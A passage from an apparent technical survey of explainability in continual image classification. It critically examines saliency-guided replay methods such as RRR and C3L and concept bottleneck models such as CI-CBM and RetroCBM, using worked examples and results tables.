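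### Copying the old network's attention

Dhar, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning without Memorizing*, developed an early penalty of this kind, for networks that can't store old photographs. Their method, LwM, uses Grad-CAM maps. Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map in one of the network's late layers, a coarse grid showing where some pattern appears in the photograph. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the score of a class c responds to each feature map, averaged over the grid, and uses these responses αₖ as weights:

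map for class c = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Suppose the bird classifier is learning warblers. The network in training and a frozen copy of its previous version process the same warbler photograph. LwM finds the old species to which the new network gives the highest score, perhaps a gull, and computes each network's map for "gull". The maps show which parts of the warbler look gull-like to each network. The full loss is

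L = L_C + βL_D + γL_AD

where L_C is the error on the new species, L_D is ordinary distillation of the old species' scores, and L_AD is the sum of the absolute differences between the two normalized maps.

Dhar and colleagues use a photograph of a telephone to illustrate why distillation might not be enough. The distillation loss was 0.09 both when an updated network still focused on the right region and when its focus had moved to a wrong one.

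The attention penalty doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, after the network had learned 60 classes, its top-five accuracy was 97.2% with all three losses and 26.8% without distillation. But adding the penalty to distillation improved on distillation alone by more than 30% once there were 40 or more classes.

Dhar and colleagues treat the first network's maps as "ideal" targets because that network had full access to the old data. They give examples where LwM's maps stay close to these targets. Rymarczyk and colleagues later included LwM in their overlap test on prototype networks. LwM's overlaps for the first three tasks were between 0.31 and 0.33, compared with 0.12 to 0.26 for plain fine-tuning and an average of 0.73 for ICICLE.

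One reason may be that LwM's target changes with each task. The network that learns warblers becomes the frozen copy for the next task, so small changes can accumulate.

### Storing a map with each photograph

Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering for the Right Reasons* (RRR), fixed the target by combining maps with replay. When a photograph x enters the store, their method also saves the network's current saliency map for it, ŝ. During later tasks it adds the penalty

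L_RRR = average over stored photographs of Σᵢ |sᵢ(x) − ŝᵢ|

where s(x) is the updated network's map and i runs over its positions. The explanation method must be differentiable, because training has to work out how each weight affects the map. Grad-CAM gave better accuracy than two pixel-level methods and takes little space. Its 7 × 7 map occupies 196 bytes, while an uncompressed colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels takes about 150,000.

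RRR raised final accuracy in all the settings below, though sometimes by only one percentage point.

| Test | Replay | Replay with RRR |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species, 11 tasks | 19.8% | 23.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs), 10 tasks | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 30.2% | 31.2% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, 10 tasks | 50.1% | 55.1% |

The bird test was especially hard because, after a first task with 100 species, the network had only five training photographs of each new species. Even joint training reached only 35.6%.

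To test the explanations, Ebrahimi and colleagues checked whether the peak of each saliency map fell on the bird. After the last task, it did for 54.0% of maps with plain replay and 58.5% with RRR. The average fall in this rate since the network learned each task was 17.4 percentage points with plain replay and 15.6 with RRR.

These figures imply that most of the improvement didn't come from better preservation. Working backwards, the average rate just after each task was about 69.8% with plain replay and 72.7% with RRR. About 2.9 points of the 4.5-point gain were present as soon as the network had learned each task, and the other 1.6 came from reduced drift. RRR also improved the final rate of TOPIC, a method that preserves the arrangement of classes in feature space, from 72.7% to 74.2%. But with RRR, TOPIC's rate fell further after each task was learned, by 2.1 points instead of 0.9. Training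 the networks to keep old maps may have made them focus on birds in general, which is useful but different from preserving particular reasons.

A later comparison by Elisha and colleagues raises a similar doubt about the accuracy gains. They tested RRR against DER++, a replay method that stores the old network's output scores instead of its saliency maps. With a ResNet-18 network, RRR beat plain replay by 6 to 8 percentage points on all five datasets, but DER++ by only 0.2 to 0.8. Most of RRR's benefit could therefore come from keeping the old scores stable. A penalty on maps can do this indirectly, since the strength of a Grad-CAM map depends on how strongly the score responds to the network's features.

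### Other uses of saliency

*Audio-Visual Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) applies the idea to videos, using stored examples to distil the previous network's spatial and temporal attention. *Saliency Guided Experience Packing for Replay in Continual Learning* (2021) uses saliency maps to choose which patches of old images to store, so that a fixed amount of memory holds more of the useful evidence. *ReReLRP* (2025) uses relevance scores for individual neurons to retain knowledge without replay.

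*XAI-Guided Continual Learning* (Proietti, Ragno and Capobianco, 2025) reviews this work and notes that only a few continual-learning methods use explainability. *XAI4CL*, their group's (KRLGroup) code repository, lists twelve such methods from 2019 to 2024 but so far reimplements only RRR and experience packing, so the others are difficult to compare under equal conditions.

### Preserving a bad map

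RRR assumes that the stored map is worth keeping. Suppose that after the first task, the classifier's map for a duck photograph gives 0.2 of the relevance to the bill and 0.8 to the pond. RRR stores (0.2, 0.8). The store also contains a few ducks on beaches, and during the next task these push the network towards using bills, so the map for the first duck becomes (0.7, 0.3). The penalty rises from 0 to

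|0.7 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.8| = 1

If the stored map had been (0.7, 0.3) and the network had moved towards ponds, the penalty would also have been 1. RRR therefore penalizes a correction as much as the opposite error. The correction can still happen if it reduces the classification loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

The mistake can also spread. If the network still relies on water when it learns terns, RRR will store the network's own maps of terns, which highlight water, and use them as targets during later tasks. Elisha and colleagues call this a "self-referential drift loop".

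Saliency maps that make bad training targets seem fairly common. In experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues, the map peaked outside the bird for 20% of correct predictions made just after training on each task with plain replay, and for 18% with RRR. These were test photographs, but the maps of the stored training photographs probably had similar faults. A map that peaks outside the bird is a poor target, even though a 7 × 7 map is too coarse to prove that the network relied on the background.

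The objection applies to some saliency methods more than others. Liu and Zhai (2022), in *Task-Adaptive Saliency Guidance for Exemplar-free Class Incremental Learning*, also guide attention with object boundaries and with low-level image signals that don't depend on the task. Elisha and colleagues group this method with RRR, but at least some of its guidance isn't copied from the old network's maps.

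No one has yet tested whether RRR makes a network rely more on a spurious cue than plain replay does. Elisha and colleagues report RRR's accuracy on two datasets with spurious cues, but not plain replay's. Their closest evidence comes from fine-tuning pretrained networks once, on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. Copying ResNet-18's existing maps didn't make it more robust, but it did little harm. With RRR, its accuracy fell from 8.6% to 7.9% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that tend to fool classifiers, and from 21.9% to 21.6% on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

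### Taking the targets from outside the network

Elisha and colleagues' own method, C3L, replaces the stored map with regions that other models choose. It works in five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists visual attributes of each class, such as "curved beak".
2. An optional filter removes attributes that appear in fewer than 15% of the photographs of their class, and sets of attributes that cover too little of the object.
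3. SAM 3, a segmentation model, marks the regions of each stored photograph that match the attributes. Together these regions form a mask.
4. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes a relevance map. It starts from the class score and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer.
5. Training adds two penalties, one for the masked regions and one for the background.

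The total loss is

L = L_task + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_stab

C3L rescales each relevance map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The concept loss is a cross-entropy between the map and the mask, calculated only inside the mask. For one photograph, it reduces to

L_concept = −(1/n) Σ_{i in mask} log sᵢ

where sᵢ is the rescaled relevance of pixel i and n is the number of pixels in the image. It reaches zero when every masked pixel has relevance 1. Because the mask comes from the photograph and the list of attributes, the network's mistakes can't affect this target.

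The background loss still uses an old map. When a photograph enters the store, C3L records the network's relevance outside the mask, b_ref. Later it compares this with the current background relevance b:

L_stab = 1 − cos(b, b_ref)

Cosine similarity ignores overall strength, so the background can fade as long as its pattern stays the same. Suppose the background relevance was 0.8 on the pond and 0.2 on the sky. Halving both adds no penalty. A correction might require removing the pond's relevance while leaving the sky at 0.2, which adds a penalty of about 0.76. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that spurious cues already present when a photograph is stored are "attenuated rather than fully removed".

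They chose not to suppress the background entirely because the attribute list may miss something useful and the setting can be legitimate evidence. For instance, a reedbed is some evidence for a reed warbler.

### Does relevance leave the background?

Neither penalty directly lowers the background's relevance. Elisha and colleagues expect this to happen through "crowding out". LRP approximately satisfies completeness, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to roughly the class score f. If ρ is the share inside the mask, then

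background relevance ≈ f(1 − ρ)

Raising ρ therefore lowers the background's relevance unless f grows enough to compensate. They present this as a hypothesis, partly because the concept loss uses rescaled maps, which no longer add up to the score. A rescaled map could be 1 everywhere except at a single background pixel and still make the concept loss zero.

To test the hypothesis, they trained a vision transformer on 200 bird species in ten tasks and followed the relevance maps for test photographs from the first task:

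| After task | Share inside the mask | Share in the background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The paper's best evidence on change over time is that relevance for old species became more concentrated on the listed attributes while the network learned 180 new species, so C3L evidently does more than preserve the first map.

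The change in shares is weaker evidence for crowding out. LRP makes the two shares add up to about 1, so when one rises, the other must fall. The shares also don't show whether the background's relevance fell in absolute terms. If the class score had doubled from 5 to 10, background relevance would have grown from 2.3 to 2.8 despite its smaller share. Elisha and colleagues followed only C3L, so we don't know how the shares would have changed with plain replay or RRR.

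### Where the accuracy gain comes from

C3L was clearly more accurate than RRR on the same 200 species. All the replay methods in the table stored 1,000 photographs. Forgetting is the average fall in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

| Method | ResNet-18: accuracy | Forgetting | Transformer: accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 64.34% | 14.25 | 70.92% | 8.48 |
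| RRR | 72.21% | 9.10 | 76.94% | 4.82 |
| RRR with LRP maps | 73.25% | 8.42 | 78.09% | 4.17 |
| C3L | 79.73% | 5.32 | 83.65% | 2.92 |
| Joint training | 83.04% | – | 86.12% | – |

Giving RRR the same kind of map as C3L added only about one point, so the choice of explanation technique explains little of C3L's lead. Another variant comes closer to testing the self-referential objection. It kept the division into mask and background but took the targets for both from the network's own earlier maps. The transformer's accuracy fell from 83.65% to 80.13% on the birds, and from 82.74% to 80.32% on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. This supports the view that outside targets are better, but the variant also replaced the cosine penalty with one that restricts the strength of background relevance, which may account for some of the difference.

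Removing C3L's concept loss lowered the transformer's accuracy on the birds by 9.9 points, and removing its background loss lowered it by 5.2 points. A substantial part of C3L's advantage therefore depends on the loss that still uses the network's own maps.

The masks also give C3L information that the other methods lack. Elisha and colleagues applied the concept loss to all training photographs, not just the stored ones. This version reached 83.91% with ResNet-18 and 87.21% with the transformer, both slightly above joint training. Joint training would normally be the upper limit, but here it didn't receive the masks. Some of C3L's gain probably comes from teaching the network more about birds, and would appear even if it learned all the tasks at once. Joint training with the masks would show how much of the gain comes from this.

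An appendix reports a test without the language and segmentation models, using a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on PartImageNet, a dataset in which people have outlined the parts of each object. C3L reached 58.83% with the human outlines and 59.12% with its automatic masks, compared with 51.34% for RRR and 44.21% for plain replay. The method evidently doesn't depend on those two models, but it needs a source of masks. The human outlines are also outside knowledge that the competing methods did not receive.

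Elisha and colleagues argue that giving the masks to a competing method would effectively turn it into C3L. That is true of some methods, but the masks could also be used in simpler ways, such as blurring the background of stored photographs before replaying them. Elisha's team tested a cruder version of C3L that used an outline of the whole object instead of its attributes. On ImageNet-R, accuracy averaged over the ten stages fell from 83.92% to 81.06%, slightly below the best competing method's 81.55%. Much of C3L's advantage seems to depend on marking particular parts of the object, which involves more than just separating it from its background.

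The automatic masks don't need to be perfect. Skipping the attribute filter reduced the transformer's accuracy on birds by only 1.2 points, to 82.47%. Replacing SAM 3 with an older segmentation system reduced accuracy on ImageNet-R by 0.8 points. In a separate check, the older system found a match for only 59% of long attribute descriptions, while SAM 3 found one for 86%, though the check counted confident matches without verifying that they were in the right place.

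### Localization and spurious cues

C3L's saliency maps also match the birds' outlines better than RRR's. With ResNet-18, C3L's overlap score was about six points higher, and its maps correctly classified 80.0% of pixels as bird or background, compared with 66.9% for RRR. A difference in explanation technique doesn't account for the gap, because an appendix specifies Grad-CAM for every method. The main text is somewhat unclear about which technique produced C3L's scores.

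The scores are still limited evidence of the network's reasons, and they describe only the final network. Elisha and colleagues note that better localization is partly expected, because C3L trains the network to place relevance on parts of the object. They also counted the most relevant half of each map's pixels as highlighted, so even an ideal map of a small bird would highlight some background.

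The tests with spurious cues avoid these problems by measuring accuracy:

| Method | Noisy ImageNet classes | Skin conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | 31.49% | 38.69% |
| Experience packing | 32.97% | 40.58% |
| BGS (a debiasing method) | 51.39% | 56.85% |
| BiasPruner (a debiasing method) | 48.52% | 58.13% |
| C3L | 64.19% | 60.47% |

In the first dataset, random noise is added to many images in one class but only 1% of the images in other classes, so a network can learn to treat noise as a sign of that class. The second dataset contains medical photographs that show light skin much more often than dark skin, so a network may learn cues that work only for lighter skin.

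C3L's lead over the specialized debiasing methods is impressive, particularly on the noisy images. But neither cue is confined to the background, as the pond behind a duck is. Random noise usually covers the whole image, and skin tone is visible in and around the affected area. A network could focus on exactly the right region and still use the noise or skin tone in it. C3L's better accuracy must therefore have a cause other than moving attention away from the cue's location. Perhaps the masks help it learn the classes better in general. Comparing each method's accuracy with and without the cue would separate resistance to the cue from overall accuracy.

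### The right region, for a different reason

A saliency map doesn't show what the network detects in the highlighted areas. In a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map of a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, each cell covers about 32 × 32 pixels, which can include both the bill and the eye of a small bird. Even if the network keeps relying on the bill, it could switch from using the bill's shape to using its colour without changing the map.

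Training a network on its saliency map makes the map a less reliable check on the network's reasons. Black and colleagues' proof about unrelated gradients implies that training could in principle improve a gradient-based map without changing any decision. A team can test whether the decisions changed too by editing the photographs. If replacing the pond with a beach lowers the duck score as much after C3L training as before, the network still relies on ponds, whatever its map looks like.

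C3L can also keep a network relying on the wrong parts of a bird. SAM 3 tends to miss features that cover less than 2% of an image, such as a small bird's eye-ring, which birdwatchers use to tell some vireos apart. When SAM 3 misses the eye-ring, relevance there counts as background, and the concept loss does not encourage it.

The attribute lists also cause a problem when new species are added, because C3L makes each species' list only once. The concept loss then trains the model to give full relevance to every listed attribute in every stored photograph. Webbed feet become better evidence for a duck once warblers are added, but their target in the concept loss stays the same.

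## Can a model keep a vocabulary of named concepts as it learns?

C3L uses phrases such as "curved beak" only during training, to mark where a network should look. A concept bottleneck model also bases its predictions on them, computing concept scores c and then class scores s:

c = W_c z
s = W_y c + b

Here z is the backbone's feature vector, each row of W_c is a detector for one concept, and each row of W_y holds one class's weights on the concepts. Suppose a photograph scores 0.8 for "flat bill" and 0.9 for "webbed feet", and the duck class gives these concepts weights of 3 and 2. The concepts then contribute 2.4 and 1.8 to the duck score. The explanation is the list of all the concepts' contributions, which add up to the class score when combined with the constant b.

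The original design needed people to label the concepts in the training photographs. Most continual versions avoid this by using a language model to list concepts for each class and a vision-language model, such as CLIP or SigLIP, to score how well each concept fits an image. The vision-language model turns the image and the concept's text into vectors, and the closer their directions, the better the fit. Lippi and Melacci's network learns its own concepts from a stream of tasks without any concept labels, but these concepts have no names.

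### What new tasks can break

Suppose the bird classifier learns ducks and gulls first and geese later. Training on geese can change what the "flat bill" detector responds to.

The vocabulary also grows as the model learns new classes. "Webbed feet" doesn't separate ducks from gulls, so the concept may be added only when the model starts learning to recognize geese. By then the duck photographs are no longer available, and the model may never learn that ducks have webbed feet too.

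Finally, W_y has the same recency bias as any output layer, even if the concept detectors still work.

The combined damage can be severe. In *Walking the Web of Concept-Class Relationships in Incrementally Trained Interpretable Models*, Agrawal, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary concept bottleneck model on 200 bird species. Its accuracy was 72% when it learned all the species at once, but 22% when it learned them in ten successive tasks, even with 500 stored examples from earlier tasks.

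### CI-CBM: old classes rebuilt from their averages

Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026), in *CI-CBM*, address all three problems without storing photographs. The backbone stays frozen, and each new task goes through five steps:

1. GPT-3 lists features of each new class, things often seen around it and broader categories it belongs to. A filter removes long phrases and any that nearly repeat a class name or an existing concept.
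2. SigLIP scores every new photograph against every concept, old and new.
3. Training adjusts the concept detectors to match SigLIP's scores, while a distillation term keeps the old detectors close to their previous scores.
4. The method generates stand-in features for each old class.
5. The final layer trains on real features of the new classes and stand-ins for the old ones, with a penalty that leaves each class only 35 to 55 concepts with non-zero weights.

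The loss in the third step is

L = −Σ_all sim(qᵢ, pᵢ) − β Σ_old sim(qᵢ, qᵢ_old)

where qᵢ lists detector i's scores on the new photographs, pᵢ lists SigLIP's, and qᵢ_old lists those of the detector before the update. The similarity is a cosine, calculated after standardizing the scores and cubing them to emphasize strong responses. Like the penalty that Rymarczyk and colleagues put on prototypes, the distillation term sees only photographs from the current task, so it protects responses to old species only indirectly.

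For the fourth step, CI-CBM stores the average feature vector μ of each class. It finds the new class whose average points in the most similar direction to the old one's, and moves that class's features across:

stand-in = new feature − μ_new + μ_old

For example, suppose features are two-dimensional and a goose photograph has features (3, 1). If the goose average is (2, 1) and the duck average is (0, 4), the stand-in duck is (3, 1) − (2, 1) + (0, 4) = (1, 4). It differs from the duck average by (1, 0), just as the goose photograph differs from the goose average.

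The current concept detectors then score the stand-in. If the new "webbed feet" detector has weights (0.2, 0.5), it gives the stand-in a score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.2. The final layer can now learn how webbed feet affect the duck score, even though no duck photographs remain.

The stand-ins have the right average, but their spread comes from another class. For example, stand-in mallards built from geese would vary too little, because male and female mallards differ much more in appearance than male and female geese do.

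On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, accuracy was 26.2% with neither distillation nor stand-ins, 26.3% with distillation alone, 68.2% with stand-ins alone and 68.8% with both. These figures, like most below, are average incremental accuracies, meaning accuracy on all classes seen so far, averaged over every stage of training. They therefore include early stages, when the model has few classes to choose from. Almost all of CI-CBM's gain in accuracy evidently comes from fixing the final layer. Distillation has little effect on accuracy but matters for another reason.

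### The Tree Swallow's new reasons

Javadi and colleagues track the final-layer weights for one species, the Tree Swallow, through a run with four tasks. Its strong positive concepts persist from the second task to the last. The later tasks mostly add negative concepts, which are features whose presence counts against classifying a bird as a Tree Swallow.

This change is appropriate. Once the classifier has been trained on Blue Jays, for example, a blue head is no longer enough for identification, and a negative weight on "crest" helps it rule out the jay. The updated explanation of an old photograph keeps the original reasons and adds reasons for rejecting birds that the earlier model had not been trained on.

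*Language Guided Concept Bottleneck Models for Interpretable Continual Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar pattern for the gazania, a flower, with its method CLG-CBM. After the first task, five of the flower's seven strongest concepts were positive and two were negative. After the last task, three of the positive ones remained in the top seven, alongside four negative ones.

Both examples track weights or contributions by concept name. "Blue head" would keep its place in the Tree Swallow's diagram even if its detector started responding to blue sky, so the diagrams can't show that the concepts kept their meaning.

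### RetroCBM: learning a concept from photographs that are gone

CI-CBM can link "webbed feet" to ducks, but it trains the "webbed feet" detector only on photographs from the task that introduced the concept and from later tasks. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* that this wastes evidence from earlier classes. They used a vision-language model to find the images that best matched each concept introduced late. On average across three datasets, 35.7% of the matches came from earlier classes.

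Their method, RetroCBM, recovers that evidence from stored averages. Let z be a photograph's features from the frozen backbone, u its vector from the vision-language model, and e the vector for the text "webbed feet". The vision-language model's score for the concept is e · u. RetroCBM fits a detector w by ridge regression, which minimises the average of

(w · z − e · u)²

plus a penalty λ‖w‖² that keeps the weights small. The solution is

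w = (S_zz + λI)⁻¹ S_zu e

where S_zz is the average of z zᵀ over all photographs so far, and S_zu is the average of z uᵀ. Each class gets equal weight in both averages.

The method works because e is the same for every photograph, so the team can take it outside the average. The team can calculate S_zz and S_zu while it has the duck photographs, delete the photographs, and multiply by e whenever someone thinks of a new concept.

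A small example shows this. Suppose z is a single number and there are two duck photographs:

| Photograph | z | u | z × u |
|---|---|---|---|
| First duck | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Second duck | 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Average | | | (1.1, 1.0) |

The team stores (1.1, 1.0) and the average of z², which is 2.5. Later it adds "webbed feet", with e = (0, 1). The dot product of the stored pair and e is 1.0. If the team still had the photographs, it would score them 0.8 and 0.6 and average 1 × 0.8 and 2 × 0.6, which also gives 1.0. With λ = 0.5, both methods give a detector of 1.0 / (2.5 + 0.5), or one third.

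RetroCBM applies the same idea to the final layer, which it trains with a squared error between each class score and a target of 1 or 0. When expanded, this error depends on the data only through averages of the concept scores, of their products with each other, and of their products with the labels. Since the concept scores are linear in z, all of these averages can be computed from S_zz and the stored class averages. Ji and colleagues compared the results with those of a version that kept features from every photograph, and they differed by at most about one part in a trillion.

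RetroCBM is exact only if both encoders stay frozen, because averages of old features can't be used once the backbone produces different ones. The detectors must also be linear and the errors squared, or the loss would depend on more than these averages. Even then, "exact" means only that RetroCBM finds the detector it would have fitted with all the photographs, which may still be a poor detector of webbed feet.

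Ji and colleagues tested the detectors on test images from the old classes. For each late concept, they took the 10% of images that the vision-language model ranked highest and checked how many were also in the detector's top 10%. Random guessing would find 10% of them. On the birds, CI-CBM found 23.0% and RetroCBM found 48.5%. A version with access to all the old photographs also found 48.5%, so forgetting doesn't explain RetroCBM's misses. A linear detector on these features apparently can't do much better.

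The old statistics probably account for less than half of RetroCBM's 25.5-percentage-point lead over CI-CBM in this recall. In a separate test on four datasets, adding them to RetroCBM raised the same recall by 3.0 to 11.7 points. The two methods also fit their detectors with different losses, which may explain much of the rest.

Linking new concepts to old classes brought a clearer gain. Ji and colleagues refitted the old classes' weights with and without access to later concepts. With access, accuracy on those classes was 7.4 points higher on the birds and 6.6 points higher on aircraft models.

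### What each method freezes, stores or regenerates

*Concept-Driven Continual Learning* (Yang, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) proposes one of the simplest ways to keep named concepts as a model learns. Its method, IN2, freezes the old concept detectors, adds new ones and limits changes to the final layer. *Tree of Concepts* (Cho, Li and Adhikari, 2026) fixes the entire vocabulary in advance, using rules from a small decision tree.

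*Learning New Concepts, Remembering the Old* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces CONCIL, which freezes the backbone after the first task and updates both layers by ridge regression. CONCIL needs concept labels for every photograph, and it sets each new concept to zero, meaning absent, for all old photographs. If "webbed feet" is first added when the model learns geese, the regression treats every earlier duck as lacking webbed feet.

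Like CI-CBM, CLG-CBM stores class averages and builds stand-ins by the same shift, but it chooses which new class to borrow from by comparing the old class's name with the new classes' image features. It trains its detectors to match CLIP, without distillation from their earlier versions.

Agrawal and colleagues' method, MuCIL, replays stored photographs together with their concept labels. The table shows accuracy on the 200 bird species, from Ji and colleagues' tests:

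| Method | Old concept detectors | Kept from old classes | 4 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN2 | Frozen | No images or averages | 36.0% | 20.4% | 13.9% |
| CONCIL | Refitted | Running statistics | 55.2% | 51.7% | 48.5% |
| MuCIL | Retrained | 500 examples | 66.2% | 65.0% | 62.3% |
| CI-CBM | Retrained with distillation | Class averages | 67.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| RetroCBM | Refitted | Class averages, averages of feature products | 72.4% | 74.2% | 75.0% |

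IN2 has the most stable detectors in the table but the lowest accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, Javadi and colleagues measured 27.5% for IN2 and 26.3% for CI-CBM when it used distillation alone, without its stand-ins. IN2's low accuracy therefore probably comes from its final layer forgetting how the concepts apply to old classes.

RetroCBM and CI-CBM can be compared fairly because both used the same backbone, vision-language model and concept lists. RetroCBM's mean accuracy across 16 settings on six datasets was 18.1% higher in relative terms. CONCIL may be at a disadvantage here, because the 61.3% that Javadi and colleagues cite for it with ten tasks comes from its original paper.

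### The cost in accuracy

Black-box methods remain more accurate in most comparisons. The most informative one is with FeTrIL, the black-box method from which CI-CBM takes its stand-in features. Both train a backbone on a large first task and then freeze it, so the main difference is the concept layer. These are Javadi and colleagues' figures for ten further tasks:

| Dataset | CI-CBM | CI-CBM with all old photographs | FeTrIL | Best black-box method listed |
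|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.5% | 63.5% | 65.2% | 68.2% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 48.3% | 50.4% | 53.1% | 57.5% |
| ImageNet subset (100 classes) | 66.2% | 71.7% | 71.2% | 75.4% |

The concept layer seems to lower performance by about five points. CI-CBM recovers some of this when it has access to all the old photographs, but it still scores four to seven points below the best method, so part of the loss is not caused by forgetting.

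The gap depends heavily on the backbone. With a large pretrained transformer, CI-CBM reached 88.0% on the birds, against 91.1% for the best black-box method. With a smaller transformer trained only on the first task, it reached 54.6% on the ImageNet subset, against 75.5% for APG. Javadi and colleagues describe CI-CBM and APG as comparable, which is hard to accept given the 21-point gap.

CLG-CBM did better against black-box methods that used the same CLIP backbone. It had the highest accuracy on Yu and colleagues' ImageNet subset, 86.8% compared with 85.0% for the runner-up, and was slightly behind the best method on CIFAR-100 in the equivalent setting.

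### How much of the stability comes from frozen models?

That runner-up was Continual-CLIP, which uses CLIP to match images to class names without any further training, so it can't forget. After the last task on the ImageNet subset, it was 75.4% accurate, compared with 79.0% for CLG-CBM. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 66.7% and 76.8%. Most of CLG-CBM's accuracy was therefore available from CLIP before continual learning began.

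Much of the explanations' stability also comes from frozen models. A detector on a fixed backbone can change only through its own weights, and a fixed vision-language model always gives the same target for "webbed feet" on a given photograph. Using these fixed targets avoids copying the network's own old mistakes, but stability that depends on frozen models is little evidence that a model can keep its concepts while learning new internal features.

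Javadi and colleagues raise the same objection to CLG-CBM, that a strong pretrained backbone may already contain what the model is supposed to learn. For CI-CBM, they respond to it with the experiments that use a backbone trained only on the first task. These address the objection only partly, because the first task held 40% to 50% of the classes, the backbone never changed afterwards, and SigLIP, which was itself pretrained on a large collection of images and texts, still supplied the concept scores.

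*VLG-CBM* (2024), a concept bottleneck method for fixed datasets, acknowledges a similar dependence on pretrained models but notes that the method can improve as those models do. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP raised CI-CBM's accuracy on the birds from 62.4% to 65.3% with ten tasks. Upgrading is awkward in continual learning, though, because the old data may be gone. RetroCBM's stored averages contain the old vision-language model's image vectors, and a team that has deleted the photographs can't recalculate them with the new model.

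### Do the scores mean what their names say?

A concept score is computed from all of the backbone's features and can carry information about more than the named concept. Researchers call this information leakage. *VLG-CBM* reports that leakage can occur even when the concept layer is untrained.

Linear algebra explains how. CI-CBM's final vocabulary for CIFAR-100 had 872 concepts, while its ResNet-18 backbone produces 512 features. If W_c has rank 512, then for any linear classifier V on the raw features, there is a final layer W_y with

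W_y W_c = V

The model could thus reproduce any linear black-box classifier exactly, even if someone shuffled the concept names. The limit of 35 to 55 concepts per class makes this harder, and *VLG-CBM* recommends such limits to control leakage. One of its measures allows an average of only five effective concepts per class.

Long lists also make it hard to show the reader a complete explanation. In one of CLG-CBM's explanations of a bird photograph, the seven concepts shown contributed less in total than the 1,993 left out.

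Some published explanations also look doubtful. When Javadi and colleagues removed a random half of the concepts, the model could no longer use "blue head" to identify the Tree Swallow and relied on "blue eyes" instead. Tree Swallows have dark eyes, so the "blue eyes" detector was presumably responding to blue plumage, though the paper presents the substitute as sensible. Another of CLG-CBM's lasting reasons for the gazania label was that the flower "fits comfortably within the palm of an adult hand", which is hard to judge from a photograph. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that language models sometimes generate concepts that aren't visual.

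Javadi and colleagues did measure directly whether detectors still matched their names. After the last task, they compared each detector's scores on the test images with CLIP's scores for every concept in the vocabulary, and checked whether the detector's own name was among the five closest matches. The results for CI-CBM with and without distillation explain why distillation matters:

| Dataset and tasks | Accuracy without / with distillation | Name in top five without / with distillation |
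|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 68.2% / 68.8% | 76.5% / 87.0% |
| ImageNet subset, 5 tasks | 66.5% / 67.8% | 54.3% / 80.6% |
| ImageNet subset, 20 tasks | 66.1% / 66.9% | 23.6% / 57.7% |

In the last row, more than three quarters of the detectors failed the test without distillation, but accuracy was less than one point lower than with it. Even with distillation, 42% failed.

The test evaluates only the final model, so it can't show how many of these failures came from drift. It also relies on CLIP to check the concepts, and CLIP may misidentify a concept that the model learned correctly from SigLIP.

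Agrawal and colleagues instead measure how much class information the concept scores contain. They train a new linear classifier on the scores for a set of classes, then train another after the model has learned later tasks. On 100 ImageNet classes, with five tasks and 2,000 stored examples, the classifier's accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 1.7 points for MuCIL. But a "webbed feet" score that actually tracked flat bills would do well on this test, because it would still help to identify ducks.

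When MuCIL replayed old photographs without their concept labels, its accuracy on the birds fell only from 81% to 78%, while a classifier trained on its concept scores fell from 79% to 14%. MuCIL predicts the class from longer vectors, one per concept, and computes the concept scores separately from the same vectors. It is not a strict bottleneck, so the scores that a user reads as an explanation can get worse without affecting the prediction.

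The most demanding test uses people's annotations of the birds' colour attributes. Ji and colleagues tested whether a late concept's detector could tell which birds within a single species showed the attribute. They report the probability that a bird with the attribute scores higher than one without it, where guessing gives 50%. RetroCBM scored 53.2%, compared with 49.0% without the old statistics. This is still close to chance, though Ji and colleagues present it as better attribute recognition. The detectors may mostly recognize species that tend to have a colour rather than the colour itself. The labels could also explain part of the low score, since birds of one species differ little and annotators make mistakes.

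Ji and colleagues also describe how a classifier can use a detector's errors. Suppose the vision-language model gives ducks and geese the same score for "webbed feet", 0.8, but the detector gives ducks 0.7 and geese 0.9. If the final layer computes the goose score minus the duck score as 2c − 1.6, where c is the detector's output, it gets −0.2 for ducks and +0.2 for geese. The model then separates the two perfectly, with an explanation based on webbed feet, even though both birds have them.

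RetroCBM includes a penalty on weights that amplify such errors between similar classes. With a weak penalty, similar classes swapped rank less often when the vision-language model's scores replaced the detectors', and accuracy fell only slightly. On the bird data, a strong penalty roughly halved the swaps but lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore depend on these errors, though a strong penalty probably also blocks legitimate uses of the concepts.

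Leakage also undermines one of the main attractions of concept bottleneck models, that a person can correct a prediction by correcting a wrong concept score. Agrawal and colleagues show examples where this works. In the example with ducks and geese, however, a user who sees the duck's webbed feet clearly and raises the score from 0.7 to 1 would change the difference from −0.2 to +0.4, and the model would switch its prediction from duck to goose.

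## How can a model be explained while data arrive in an unbroken stream?

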